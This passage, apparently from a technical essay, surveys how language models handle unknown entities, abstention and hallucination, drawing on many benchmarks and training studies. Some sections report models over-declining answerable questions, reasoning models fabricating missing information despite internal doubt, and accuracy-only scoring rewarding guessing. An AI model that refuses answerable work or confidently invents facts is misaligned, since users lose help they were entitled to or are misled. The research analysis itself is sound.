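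Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers more than questions. Human conversation may also be a poor example to learn from. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people rarely ask directly about an ambiguous reference, whereas a language model sometimes does. In one dialogue, the model offered two interpretations of "the previous one".

The same problem arises when a user gives a description that fits more than one entity. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InteractComp*, wrote 210 questions that each describe an obscure target only by what it has in common with a better-known lookalike. The models could search the web, put yes-or-no questions to a simulated user, or answer. These are GPT-5's results:

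| What GPT-5 could use | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Neither search nor questions | 7.6% |
| Search only | 9.5% |
| Questions only | 25.2% |
| Search and questions | 13.7% |
| All the missing details, given at the start | 67.9% |

Of 17 models that could both search and ask questions, GPT-5 scored highest, at 13.7 per cent. It did better when it could only ask, perhaps because it otherwise searched instead of asking. Requiring it to ask eight questions before answering raised its accuracy from 20 to 40 per cent.

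Asking more questions does not always help. GPT-4o mini asked in 74 per cent of its turns and got only 7 per cent of the answers right. Claude Sonnet 4 gained little from being made to ask, since in 88 per cent of its failures it had asked and searched but still chose the wrong candidate. The scores are low partly because Deng and colleagues rewrote any question that at least two of three test models, including GPT-5, could answer without asking.

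### Search as a substitute for a knowledge base

A search index gives a language model something like the knowledge base it otherwise lacks. If the search returns nothing, the model is in the position of a linker with no candidates.

How much an empty result shows depends on whom the model was looking for. Suppose that, before the search, a person is 90 per cent likely to exist, and that an invented name never produces a result. If a search finds a real person of this kind with probability h, then

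P(exists | nothing found) = 0.9(1 − h) / (0.9(1 − h) + 0.1).

For a government minister, h might be 0.95, so the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.31. For a clerk in a small town, h might be 0.1, and the probability hardly changes, from 0.9 to 0.89. (All these inputs are invented.)

A search for a person's name often returns something, but the result may be about a namesake. A search for the journalist Peter Blackburn could return the page of a politician of the same name, and the model might use it without comparing the dates. *SearchAuditor* (2026) describes a similar error by a search agent built on Kimi K2.6, which had to identify a person from three clues, including a degree in economics. The agent found one promising result, searched for more about that man and gave his surname, which was wrong. It should have checked him against each clue separately.

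A page about the right person may also contain very little. If an obscure official appears only in a list of people at a meeting, the page shows only that the official was there, but a model may add other details and cite the page for them. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of error in answers to research questions. With web search, about 7 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's claims had a faulty reference, but 29.5 per cent contained details that the source did not support. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the figures were 6.4 and 51.6 per cent. The unsupported details arose partly because the models could not open many of the papers, which were PDFs.

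Searches also miss pages in other languages and scripts. A query for "Yusuf Karimov" may not find a page that spells the name "Jusuf Karimow" or writes it in Cyrillic. Once a search finds a page, dates and family ties are better evidence of identity than spelling. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested five models on people in sources about the Mongol world. On five items in which two different people had identical names, no model answered correctly from the names alone. With evidence from the sources, one model, Sol, got four right and abstained on the fifth. On 60 items that crossed scripts, the models were 87 to 100 per cent accurate with such evidence.

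Finally, several pages may repeat the same error. Ten websites that copied one wrong birth year count as one piece of evidence, but a model that counts matching pages grows more confident with each copy. Even one wrong page can mislead a model. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and tested whether small models would abstain. As the title indicates, instructing them to abstain did not solve the problem.

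### Abstention with and without search

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent, but eight of the nine models became worse at abstaining on the unanswerable ones. Most of that decline came from one small model, Hermes 3, whose rate of correct abstention fell from 60.8 to 27.5 per cent. The other eight lost 2.5 percentage points on average.

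The models were worst at questions that lacked necessary details, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", where "Georgia" could mean the country or the US state. They abstained or asked for clarification on 27.7 per cent of such questions without search and on 22 per cent with it.

An older study, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found larger changes when it compared how often three models abstained before and after they received retrieved documents.

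| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this decline is desirable, because the documents contained answers that the models lacked. But when the documents didn't have enough information, the models still often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

One reason may be that documents rarely record what is absent, such as the fact that a town has never had an official of a certain name. Xie and colleagues found that only 13 to 22 per cent of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Models abstained correctly 89 to 99 per cent of the time when all the evidence indicated this, but only 16 to 20 per cent of the time when all of it seemed to support an answer. Adding examples of good abstention to the prompt raised six models'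 average rate of correct abstention from 50.2 to 63.4 per cent and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points.

Search can also cause the opposite error, a false NIL. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that could name the football player Colin Kaepernick's team without documents. When it was given documents that lacked the answer and told to use only those, it replied that it did not have enough information. With true but irrelevant passages, it abstained all 147 times. *MuninAI* (2026) found that three models did worse with five retrieved documents than with none. Two of the three, both Qwen models, often declined because a fact was missing from the documents.

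The instruction in the Kaepernick test limited the model's knowledge base to the documents, so anything missing from them counted as unknown. That suits an assistant meant to answer only from a company's files. A general assistant should be free to say that its search found nothing but that it recalls an answer, which the user may want to check.

Despite these problems, search often makes answers more accurate. In Fan and colleagues' tests on law, research, medicine and programming, search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's overall hallucination rate from 60 to 30.2 per cent, and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8 to 38.2 per cent. Those tests did not focus on people with rare or shared names, for whom a search is more likely to return the wrong page.

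### What linkers do after NIL

After returning NIL, a linker can work out which unlinked mentions refer to the same missing entity. *NASTyLinker* (Heist and Paulheim, 2023) illustrates the task with four Wikipedia lists that contain the name "James Lake". The name refers to a lake in Ontario, a lake in Montana, a musician and a soap opera character, and only the Ontario lake has its own page. As in the TAC contests, the linker should give each of the other three its own identifier.

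NASTyLinker compares mentions with entries and also with one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then measures how well a mention m fits an entry e along a chain of similar mentions:

φ*(m, e) = max Π φ(u, v),

where the product runs over the links in a chain from m to e, and the maximum is taken over all chains. Suppose one mention of James Lake matches the Ontario entry at 0.9, a second mention matches the first at 0.8, and a third matches the second at 0.9. The second mention then fits the entry at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the third at 0.72 × 0.9 = 0.648. With a threshold of 0.75, NASTyLinker links only the first mention to the Ontario lake. Because the other two are similar to each other, they become a new group that stands for one missing entity.

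Grouping mentions of entities that have no entry is harder than linking mentions to existing entries. On a test set built from Wikipedia and Wikidata, NASTyLinker had an F1 score of 90.4 for entities with an entry and 43.7 for those without one. It did much better on Wikipedia's lists and tables, where it sorted 13.4 million mentions into 7.6 million new entities. In a manual check, it handled 64 of 71 mentions of missing entities correctly. These mentions were easier to group because a missing entity had 1.7 mentions on average, compared with 4.6 in the test set.

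Later work also gives each new entity a description. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, extracted 1.6 million entities from GPT-5.1's knowledge. For each name that came up, they had a model choose one of the existing entries, "None of the above" or "Unsure". If the model chose "None of the above", they created a new entry with a short description based on the fact in which the name had appeared. For example, if an actor's notable works include "Munich", the new entry is for the film, not the city.

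Manual checks found few errors with shared names. All 100 sampled pairs of entries with the same name referred to different entities, and 2 of 100 decisions to treat two uses of a name as the same entity were wrong. When the names differed, 9 of 100 such decisions were wrong.

A model can also merge two people because their names appear in similar contexts. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), two Claude models judged whether 372 pairs of similar author names referred to the same researcher. They agreed on only 42 per cent of the pairs. Both were highly confident of a match in seven cases, but one of those was wrong: the two researchers shared a surname and coauthors but had clearly different given names.

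### A conversation about an unlisted official

A chatbot can use the same idea within a conversation. In an invented example, a user writes that Ilse Brandvik, the harbour clerk in a small town, has rejected their application for a mooring, and asks who she is and how to appeal. The model replies that it does not recognise her name and knows only what the user has said about her job and her decision. It offers to draft an appeal and asks what reason she gave.

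The user answers that, according to her letter, the boat is two metres too long. The model now has the equivalent of a provisional entry, with a name, a job, a decision and a reason, all from the user. It drafts an appeal from these facts, leaving blanks for the date and the harbour office's address. It does not invent an email address, a superior or an opinion about houseboats for Brandvik. Hu and colleagues' method would be risky here because it has the model write the new entity's description, and a model that doesn't recognise Brandvik can only guess at anything the user hasn't supplied.

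Then the user asks whether she is the Brandvik convicted of fraud last year. The model replies that it has no evidence that they are the same person, and that a shared surname is not enough. It keeps the conviction out of the letter. If the user later refers to "the clerk", the model applies the earlier facts to her. If the user mentions another Ilse Brandvik, who teaches at a school, the model keeps the two apart unless evidence shows they are the same person.

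Invented details would do more damage in a longer conversation than in a single reply, because they stay in the conversation. Fan and colleagues found that between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again in later ones. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier statement by the assistant lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 percentage points when the evidence was neutral, but lowered gpt-oss's by only 6.7 points. When a user insisted on a claim instead, gpt-oss's abstention rate rose by 41.3 points, possibly because the user was asking it to confirm something it could not.

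### What each wording claims

"I don't know", "I found no record" and "no such person exists" make different claims, so they need different evidence.

| Wording | Evidence needed | When it would be misleading |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know who she is" | The model cannot recall or find anything reliable about her | The model is withholding what it knows for privacy reasons |
| "I found no record of her" | A search that actually took place, with suitable spellings and sources | The model has not searched |
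| "No such person exists" | A complete list of the people who could fit, or proof that someone made her up | The model has only an empty search result |

The second wording is easy to misuse. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it about Michael Batkin when answering from its training, but a user could reasonably conclude that the model had looked him up. "I don't recognise that name" would have been accurate. After a real search, the model should list the sources it checked, for example "I searched the council's website and two local newspapers and found no mention of her". The user can then see that the search didn't include the harbour office's staff list.

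The third wording is rarely justified for a private person. Even for the minister in the earlier calculation, an empty search left a 31 per cent chance that the person existed. A complete and current staff list would at least justify stating that nobody called Ilse Brandvik works at the harbour office now. But she may have worked there when she rejected the application, or the user may have misspelled her name.

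## How open-ended factual questions differ from unknown-entity questions

Questions about unknown entities often have a short answer, such as a name, a date or a place. Open-ended questions ask for explanations, which may contain dozens of claims, and the model may have reliable information about only some of them. A linker can only return one entry or NIL. A language model can also give a less precise answer, leave out uncertain claims, or point out a mistake in the question.

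### Three questions about one society

Suppose a user asks three questions about the Tarn Valley Lacemakers' Society, an invented organisation.

| | Did it exist? | When was it founded? | Why did it decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Yes or no | A date, more or less precise | Countless explanations, each with several claims |
| Test of correctness | One reliable record proves "yes", but "no" needs a complete list | Comparison with a documented date | Evidence for each claim, and for its importance as a cause |
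| What "I don't know" means | The model has no reliable evidence either way | It can't recall the date, though it may know the decade | Unclear: it may lack the whole explanation or only part of it |
| What the question presupposes | Nothing about the society | That it existed | That it existed and declined |

There is a good case for treating the question about the founding date much like linking. The model gives each candidate year a probability and replies "I don't know" if none reaches the threshold. Anyone with the right record can check the answer, and a wrong year resembles a false link. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* accepts this approach for short answers, which it says can reasonably be treated as a single decision.

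The approach does not work for the question about the society's decline, because nobody can list all the possible explanations, and two historians could give different ones that are both defensible. A reply can also be wrong even if every claim in it is true. For example, machine-made lace may have become cheap just as the society lost members, even though the decline happened because a treasurer stole the society's funds.

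Deciding whether to give or withhold a long reply as a whole can also withhold many correct claims. Suppose a reply contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right. The probability that all of them are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If the model answers only when this probability is at least 0.75, it will abstain, although we would expect 19 of the 20 claims to be right.

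### A decade in place of a date

Even for the founding date, a choice between an exact answer and NIL leaves out the useful option of a less precise answer. A model that can't determine whether the year was 1884 or 1887 can truthfully answer "in the 1880s". Most entity linkers can't give this kind of answer, because a knowledge base has no entry for "one of these two men".

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) introduced a test that accepts answers at several levels of precision, so both "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are right for Barack Obama's date of birth. The paper also tested a method that samples several answers and combines them into one that is only as precise as their agreement allows. This raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average, and by more for rare entities. Some gain is inevitable because vague answers are easier to get right, so a fair score has to give them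 less credit.

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, propose such a score. For dates, an answer that leaves open an interval of w years is worth

G = log(1000 / w) / log(1000 × 365)

if it is right. An exact day is therefore worth 1, and an answer that only names the millennium is worth 0. A wrong answer costs 1 point and abstention scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of pG − (1 − p), so it beats abstention if p is greater than 1 / (1 + G). The last two columns of the table use invented probabilities.

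| Answer | Value if right | Minimum p | Model's p | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact day | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Year | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Decade | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Century | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

This model should give the year. With a choice only between the exact day and "I don't know", it would have to abstain.

Ellinger and Groh tested four models on the birth and death dates of prominent people. Ministral 3, with 3 billion parameters, was right 38.36 per cent of the time. When the researchers shortened its full dates to years, this rose to 74.53 per cent, which means that many of its wrong dates contained the right year.

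The researchers then trained the models to choose the precision themselves. For each training question about a date or place, they sampled 20 answers and used the most precise value that at least 16 of them supported as the target. If the answers agreed too little, the target was "I don't know". The table shows the average score for dates, multiplied by 100. "Best fixed precision" means that the researchers picked the level of precision that scored best on the test and shortened all of a model's more precise dates to that level.

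| Model | Before training | Best fixed precision | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5, 1.2 billion parameters | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3, 3 billion | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

Ministral and Qwen clearly did better when they varied the precision of their answers than when they kept to a fixed level, even though that level was chosen using the test results. Gemma did worse. In an automatic comparison on other kinds of question, Gemma's original answer was rated better than the trained model's 1,103 times, and in 916 of those cases the trained model had answered wrongly where the original had abstained. A model that learns to give vaguer answers may therefore abstain too rarely.

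The people in this test are famous, and agreement among answers is weaker evidence when the subject is obscure. Sixteen answers might all place the lacemakers' society in the nineteenth century only because many such societies date from then.

### Leaving out single claims

In a long reply, a model can decide separately whether to make each claim. FActScore, the 2023 measure that Chiang and Lee adapted for shared names, was an early way to judge such replies. It gives the share of claims that are supported, so a biography with a single safe claim can score 100 per cent. Researchers therefore also need to measure how much information a reply contains.

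In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to list its claims and state its confidence in each. A further prompt turns the claims above a chosen confidence threshold into the final reply, with the confidence shown beside each one. In the last stage of training, a right claim earned 0.4 points and a wrong one lost 0.6, so a claim was worth making only if it was more than 60 per cent likely to be right. This applies the scoring rule for whole answers to single claims, with a penalty 1.5 times the reward.

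The share of correct claims in biographies rose from 45.7 to 65.9 per cent. But the AUROC of the model's confidence in those claims was 0.676, slightly below the 0.691 for the original model's token probabilities. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from the choice of claims, and less from better detection of wrong ones. When Liu and Wang raised the penalty for each claim from 0.6 to 1, the model became too cautious and its replies covered fewer of the relevant facts.

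A model can also make a doubtful claim vaguer instead of deleting it. In the method from *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, the model splits its reply into claims and states its confidence in each. If a claim falls below a confidence threshold, the model writes vaguer versions and keeps the most precise one that meets it. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) also controls the precision of each claim separately.

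To measure how much a vaguer claim preserves, the study counts the entities that fit it. If E is the set of all people and E_c the set of people who fit the claim c, the information in c is

I(c) = 1 − log |E_c| / log |E|.

Wikidata had about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 for information and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing the first claim with the second keeps about 70 per cent of the information, while deleting it keeps none.

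The study compared the two approaches by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which summarises the error rate over different amounts of retained information. For GPT-5.2's biographies, replacing claims instead of deleting them reduced this area by 36 per cent. On LongFact, which covers a wider range of subjects, the reduction was 11 per cent. Across five models, the average reduction was 21 per cent for biographies and 13 per cent for LongFact.

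These results may not hold for obscure subjects, because the study's fact-checking program labelled a claim unsupported if it found no evidence on Wikipedia. This closed-world assumption works fairly well for notable people, but most true claims about a small lacemakers' society would count as errors.

An explanation can also mislead by leaving out claims. Suppose a model has high confidence that the society lost members because of cheap machine-made lace, but less confidence that its debts had already forced it to sell its hall. If the model leaves out the debts, the rest is true but suggests the wrong main cause. The model should say that the explanation is incomplete, because the user can't see what was left out.

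### Correcting the question

If the society never declined but merged with a larger one in 1921 while thriving, the best reply to the question about its decline is to tell the user about the merger. Unlike a NIL prediction, this correction requires knowledge of the society.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. Each claim was phrased in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Even with reasoning, the models failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims, and 37 to 70 per cent when the user demanded an article.

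Reasoning made every model better at rejecting false claims, but sometimes worse at judging true ones. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 improved from 54.7 to 67.2 per cent on false claims but fell from 76.8 to 69.8 per cent on true ones, so part of its gain came from disagreeing more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) also found that checking presuppositions poorly makes models worse at ordinary questions.

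A model should therefore contradict the user only if it has evidence of its own, such as the merger.

### Testing recognition before facts

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a model recognises an entity before checking the facts in its answer. A program picks an entity from Wikidata and generates a request for an overview of about 200 words that includes three facts, such as occupation, place of birth and children. The request includes the years of a person's life, or the type of any other entity, to distinguish namesakes. The instructions tell the model to decline if it doesn't know the entity well enough.

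A filter then compares the reply with the entity's Wikipedia description. If they don't match, the reply counts as a hallucination about the entity and earns nothing. If they match, each correct fact earns one of three possible points. Declining earns one point. The final score is the share of possible points, adjusted for difficulty.

The table shows seven of the 25 models. For the last five, the shares of wrong and matching replies are calculated from the published rates.

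| Model | Declined | Wrong about the entity | Matched the entity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.20% | 30.00% | 38.80% | 28.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.53% | 58.67% | 38.80% | 19.5 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 55.93% | 22% | 22% | 29.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.67% | 4% | 46% | 49.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.40% | 7% | 44% | 46.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.40% | 22% | 78% | 48.1 |
| GPT-5 | 10.07% | 7% | 83% | 65.6 |

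Llama and Gemma recognised the same share of entities, but Llama hallucinated about half as often because it declined more. Llama scored higher only because of the credit for declining, which added about 10 points to its score and 1 to Gemma's. Both earned between 18 and 19 points from correct facts.

Robertson and colleagues warn that declining too often makes a model less useful, and name GPT-oss-20B, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 as examples. Decline rates alone don't show how many of the declined questions these models could have answered. But GPT-oss-20B declined most often and was wrong about the entity in half of its remaining replies, so it was not good at choosing when to decline. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini had similar scores, although GPT-5 mini declined half the questions and GPT-4.1 mini declined almost none.

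The scoring also discourages partial answers, because any fact missing from a reply counts as wrong. A model that correctly describes the lacemakers' society but admits to knowing none of the three requested facts gets no points, while a model that declines the whole question gets one. Training on this score would therefore push a model towards an all-or-nothing choice like a linker's.

Larger models mostly recognised the entity but still got details wrong. About 40 per cent of the replies from the more capable models had exactly one wrong or missing fact. Some of these errors probably resemble Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy, where the model recognised the name but lacked the requested fact.

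The filter is only moderately reliable. With the most lenient threshold, which rarely rejected a good reply, its decisions matched those of human judges 78 per cent of the time. The judges found that about a third of the replies it accepted did not describe the right entity.

### Six kinds of unanswerable question

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 data sets into six kinds. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B abstained on each kind.

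| Kind | Example | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date information | The current audience score of a television series | 95% |
| Unclear intent | When "we" last missed a basketball tournament | 82% |
| Unknown answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics | 79% |
| Subjective question | A moral dilemma without an agreed answer | 73% |
| Missing context | A dog's dose per kilogram, without its weight | 69% |
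| False premise | Whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds | 53% |

Most of these distinctions would be of little use in entity linking. Unclear intent resembles a name shared by several entities, and out-of-date information resembles an entity that arose after the knowledge base was finished. The other four have no close counterpart there.

The percentages also combine very different replies. An automatic judge counted a reply as abstention if it asked for clarification, corrected a false premise, gave several points of view or added a suitable caveat. So "Leopards don't have wings" counts as abstention, although it shows knowledge. The judge agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time.

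None of the six kinds of question in *AbstentionBench* is specifically about obscure but real entities. Most of its questions would be unanswerable for anyone with the same information, whereas the founding date of the lacemakers' society may be in a local archive. A model that does well on the benchmark may therefore still invent a date for the society.

Models may not need a separate signal for each kind of question, since the single margin that Nguyen and colleagues measured was better than chance on more than one kind. But the margin can only indicate whether to abstain. The model still has to choose whether to correct a premise, ask for a missing detail or say that it doesn't know.

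### Reasoning and abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training a model to reason made it less likely to abstain when it should. They compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. Average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 78 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B to 81 per cent for DeepSeek R1 Distill, but the rate of correct abstention fell from 66 to 46 per cent. Accuracy rose from 75 per cent for Qwen2.5 32B to 80 per cent for s1.1, while correct abstention fell from 71 to 43 per cent. Correct abstention fell by an average of 24 points across the two pairs.

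Giving s1.1 more room to reason raised its accuracy on mathematics and science but did not improve its abstention, and sometimes made it worse. Model size made almost no difference, as Llama 3.1 abstained correctly 66 per cent of the time with 8 billion parameters and 68 per cent with 405 billion. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain.

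Newer models show the same weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. Even with a prompt stating that information might be missing, the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were on average better at abstaining. The reasoning models detected that something was missing after at most about a quarter of their reasoning, but then kept reasoning. Further training that discouraged this made them abstain correctly more often with little loss of accuracy, so reasoning does not inevitably cause the weakness.

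These results seem to conflict with those of Sathyanathan and colleagues, whose models rejected more false claims when they reasoned. This may be because the tasks differ. To reject a false claim, a model has to recall a fact that contradicts it, and reasoning helps with recall. When a maths problem lacks a number, the model has to stop, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to assume a value. If the question is when an obscure society was founded, reasoning might help the model recall the date or help it make up a plausible one.

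Even the newest models in these comparisons have at most 32 billion parameters. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested larger ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks in which an AI agent should sometimes not act. Both held back in about two thirds of the cases where they should have, counting only tasks whose ordinary version they could complete. GPT-5.4 did no better than the older GPT-5. But holding back from an action is different from declining to state a fact, so these results are only indirect evidence about how such models would answer questions about the lacemakers' society.

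## Training a model to abstain and measuring whether it does so correctly

Zhu and colleagues' linkers needed a few hundred examples labelled NIL before they learned to decline. A language model also has to learn when to reply "I don't know", but the right label for a question depends on what that model can recall. Developers have tried to teach this with labelled examples and with rewards. With either method, a model may keep inventing facts about unfamiliar people, or start to decline questions it could have answered.

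### Examples labelled "I don't know"

R-Tuning, a method from 2024, trains a model on questions it can't answer, with "I don't know" as the correct reply. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of it on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They had the model answer each training question 256 times. If it was wrong every time, they replaced the answer in the training data with "I don't know". They then trained the model to imitate the examples.

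This labelling method counts many guesses as knowledge. Suppose a model knows nothing about an organisation but names the right country in 2 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 256 is right is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4 per cent. The training data would then keep the country as the correct reply and teach the model to answer a question when it can only guess.

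R-Tuning reduced wrong answers, but it also reduced right ones. When Llama had to answer from memory, its wrong answers fell from 53.1 to 33.5 per cent and its right answers fell from 32.1 to 19.9 per cent, averaged over four sets of questions. The model also abstained on a different kind of task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it abstained 91.3 per cent of the time, and its accuracy fell from 83 to 2.4 per cent. Training on short answers without any working probably caused some of this drop, because ordinary fine-tuning, with no "I don't know" examples, also lowered accuracy, to 16.3 per cent.

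### Training on unfamiliar facts

Developers could instead try to teach the model the missing facts. *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) tested this with seven equal-sized training sets of questions based on Wikidata, in which the share of facts unknown to the model ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. All three models tested got fewer test questions right as the share of unknown facts rose, and longer training made the effect worse. Because the models had not been trained to abstain, they gave fluent wrong answers to nearly all the questions they no longer got right.

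When the researchers adjusted a single internal feature in models trained only on unknown facts, the models recovered many correct answers. A model trained on known facts could also supply between 72 and 87 per cent of the recovered facts. Training on unknown facts therefore seems to disrupt recall of facts that the model still encodes.

An earlier study by Kang and colleagues (2024) suggests why labels such as R-Tuning's have an effect. In Dimakopoulos and colleagues' summary, models learn to mimic the kind of response that was paired with unfamiliar examples in training. A model trained on obscure people paired with confident birthplaces will give confident birthplaces for other obscure people, but it should abstain if the training response was "I don't know". On this account, the model learns to abstain when a person is unfamiliar, so the training will help less with someone like Andrej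 Karpathy, whose name is familiar even when the requested fact is not.

### Rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

TruthRL, Wei and colleagues' own method, uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each question, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The strength of the push for a reply with reward r is

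Â = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If R of G replies are right and W are wrong, the mean reward is (R − W) / G. An abstention earns 0, so it is above average exactly when W is greater than R. Training therefore encourages the model to abstain on questions it gets wrong more often than right, which amounts to a threshold of 50 per cent.

The researchers also tried a binary reward, with 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Wrong answers and abstentions then earn the same reward, so the model has no reason to prefer abstaining over answering wrongly. Abstention soon almost disappeared. TruthRL's reward has a related weakness, because it can only strengthen replies the model already produces. Models such as Bielik, which never declined in Brzezinka's tests, would probably need some examples of abstention first.

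The table shows Llama's results when it answered from memory. Each cell gives the percentage of wrong answers followed by the percentage of right answers, and the remaining responses are abstentions. The researchers trained the model only on questions from CRAG.

| Training | CRAG | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 / 40.1 | 49.2 / 43.9 | 53.9 / 34.0 | 64.7 / 10.5 |
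| R-Tuning | 39.5 / 25.8 | 42.5 / 25.9 | 26.7 / 23.2 | 25.2 / 4.5 |
| Binary reward | 57.2 / 42.8 | 52.6 / 47.4 | 59.8 / 40.2 | 83.6 / 16.4 |
| TruthRL | 16.3 / 38.7 | 30.9 / 43.8 | 18.9 / 33.2 | 16.0 / 8.2 |

On average, the R-Tuning model abstained on 47 per cent of questions and the TruthRL model on 49 per cent. But the TruthRL model answered 31 per cent of all questions correctly, compared with only 19.9 per cent for R-Tuning, so it was much better at choosing when to abstain. It also kept its ability in mathematics, solving 84.6 per cent of the GSM8K problems and abstaining on 2.7 per cent.

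The results for Qwen are weaker. TruthRL lowered Qwen's average share of right answers from 22.7 to 18.6 per cent, and on Natural Questions and MuSiQue it did slightly worse than R-Tuning when scored by right answers minus wrong ones. The evidence on transfer is also indirect. HotpotQA and MuSiQue differ from the training data mainly in requiring several facts to be combined, and the comparison doesn't separate people from places or organisations, so a model that learned to abstain on obscure films might still invent the founder of an obscure school.

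Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The next table shows how this changed Llama's results on CRAG when it could use retrieved documents. The implied threshold follows from the cost rule for setting thresholds, and the last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right − wrong | Right − 3 × wrong |
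|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

The researchers conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance, but they measure balance as right answers minus wrong ones, which is exactly what this reward maximises. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the reward of 0.5 is best.

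A more elaborate reward gave the model a point for abstaining on questions it had got wrong in all 256 attempts before training. This lowered the score from 37.2 to 32.7, probably because the labels stayed fixed while the model's ability to answer changed.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

The binary reward treats an abstention as a wrong answer, and so do most tests of language models. If a right answer scores 1 point and everything else scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing beats "I don't know" whenever p is above 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a main reason models still invent answers after post-training. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, can give some, but under its scoring guide "I don't know"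 may still score lower than an answer with invented details.

In entity linking, a correct NIL earns the same credit as a correct link. Suppose a linker estimates a 30 per cent chance that its best candidate is right and a 60 per cent chance that the entity has no entry. It can expect 0.6 points for NIL and 0.3 for the link. On a test that gives no credit for abstaining, a language model that is 30 per cent sure who founded a school can expect 0.3 points for giving the name and 0 for abstaining. The linker's answer key contains NIL wherever that is the right answer, whereas the key for the founder question contains a name even if the model has never encountered it. Some newer tests do give credit for abstaining. Robertson and colleagues, for example, award one point out of three.

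A later paper by the same group reports that on SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four larger models. The model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. For GPT-5, this lowered accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt set a penalty of 1 point for wrong answers, the safeguard raised the average score from 0.18 to 0.30.

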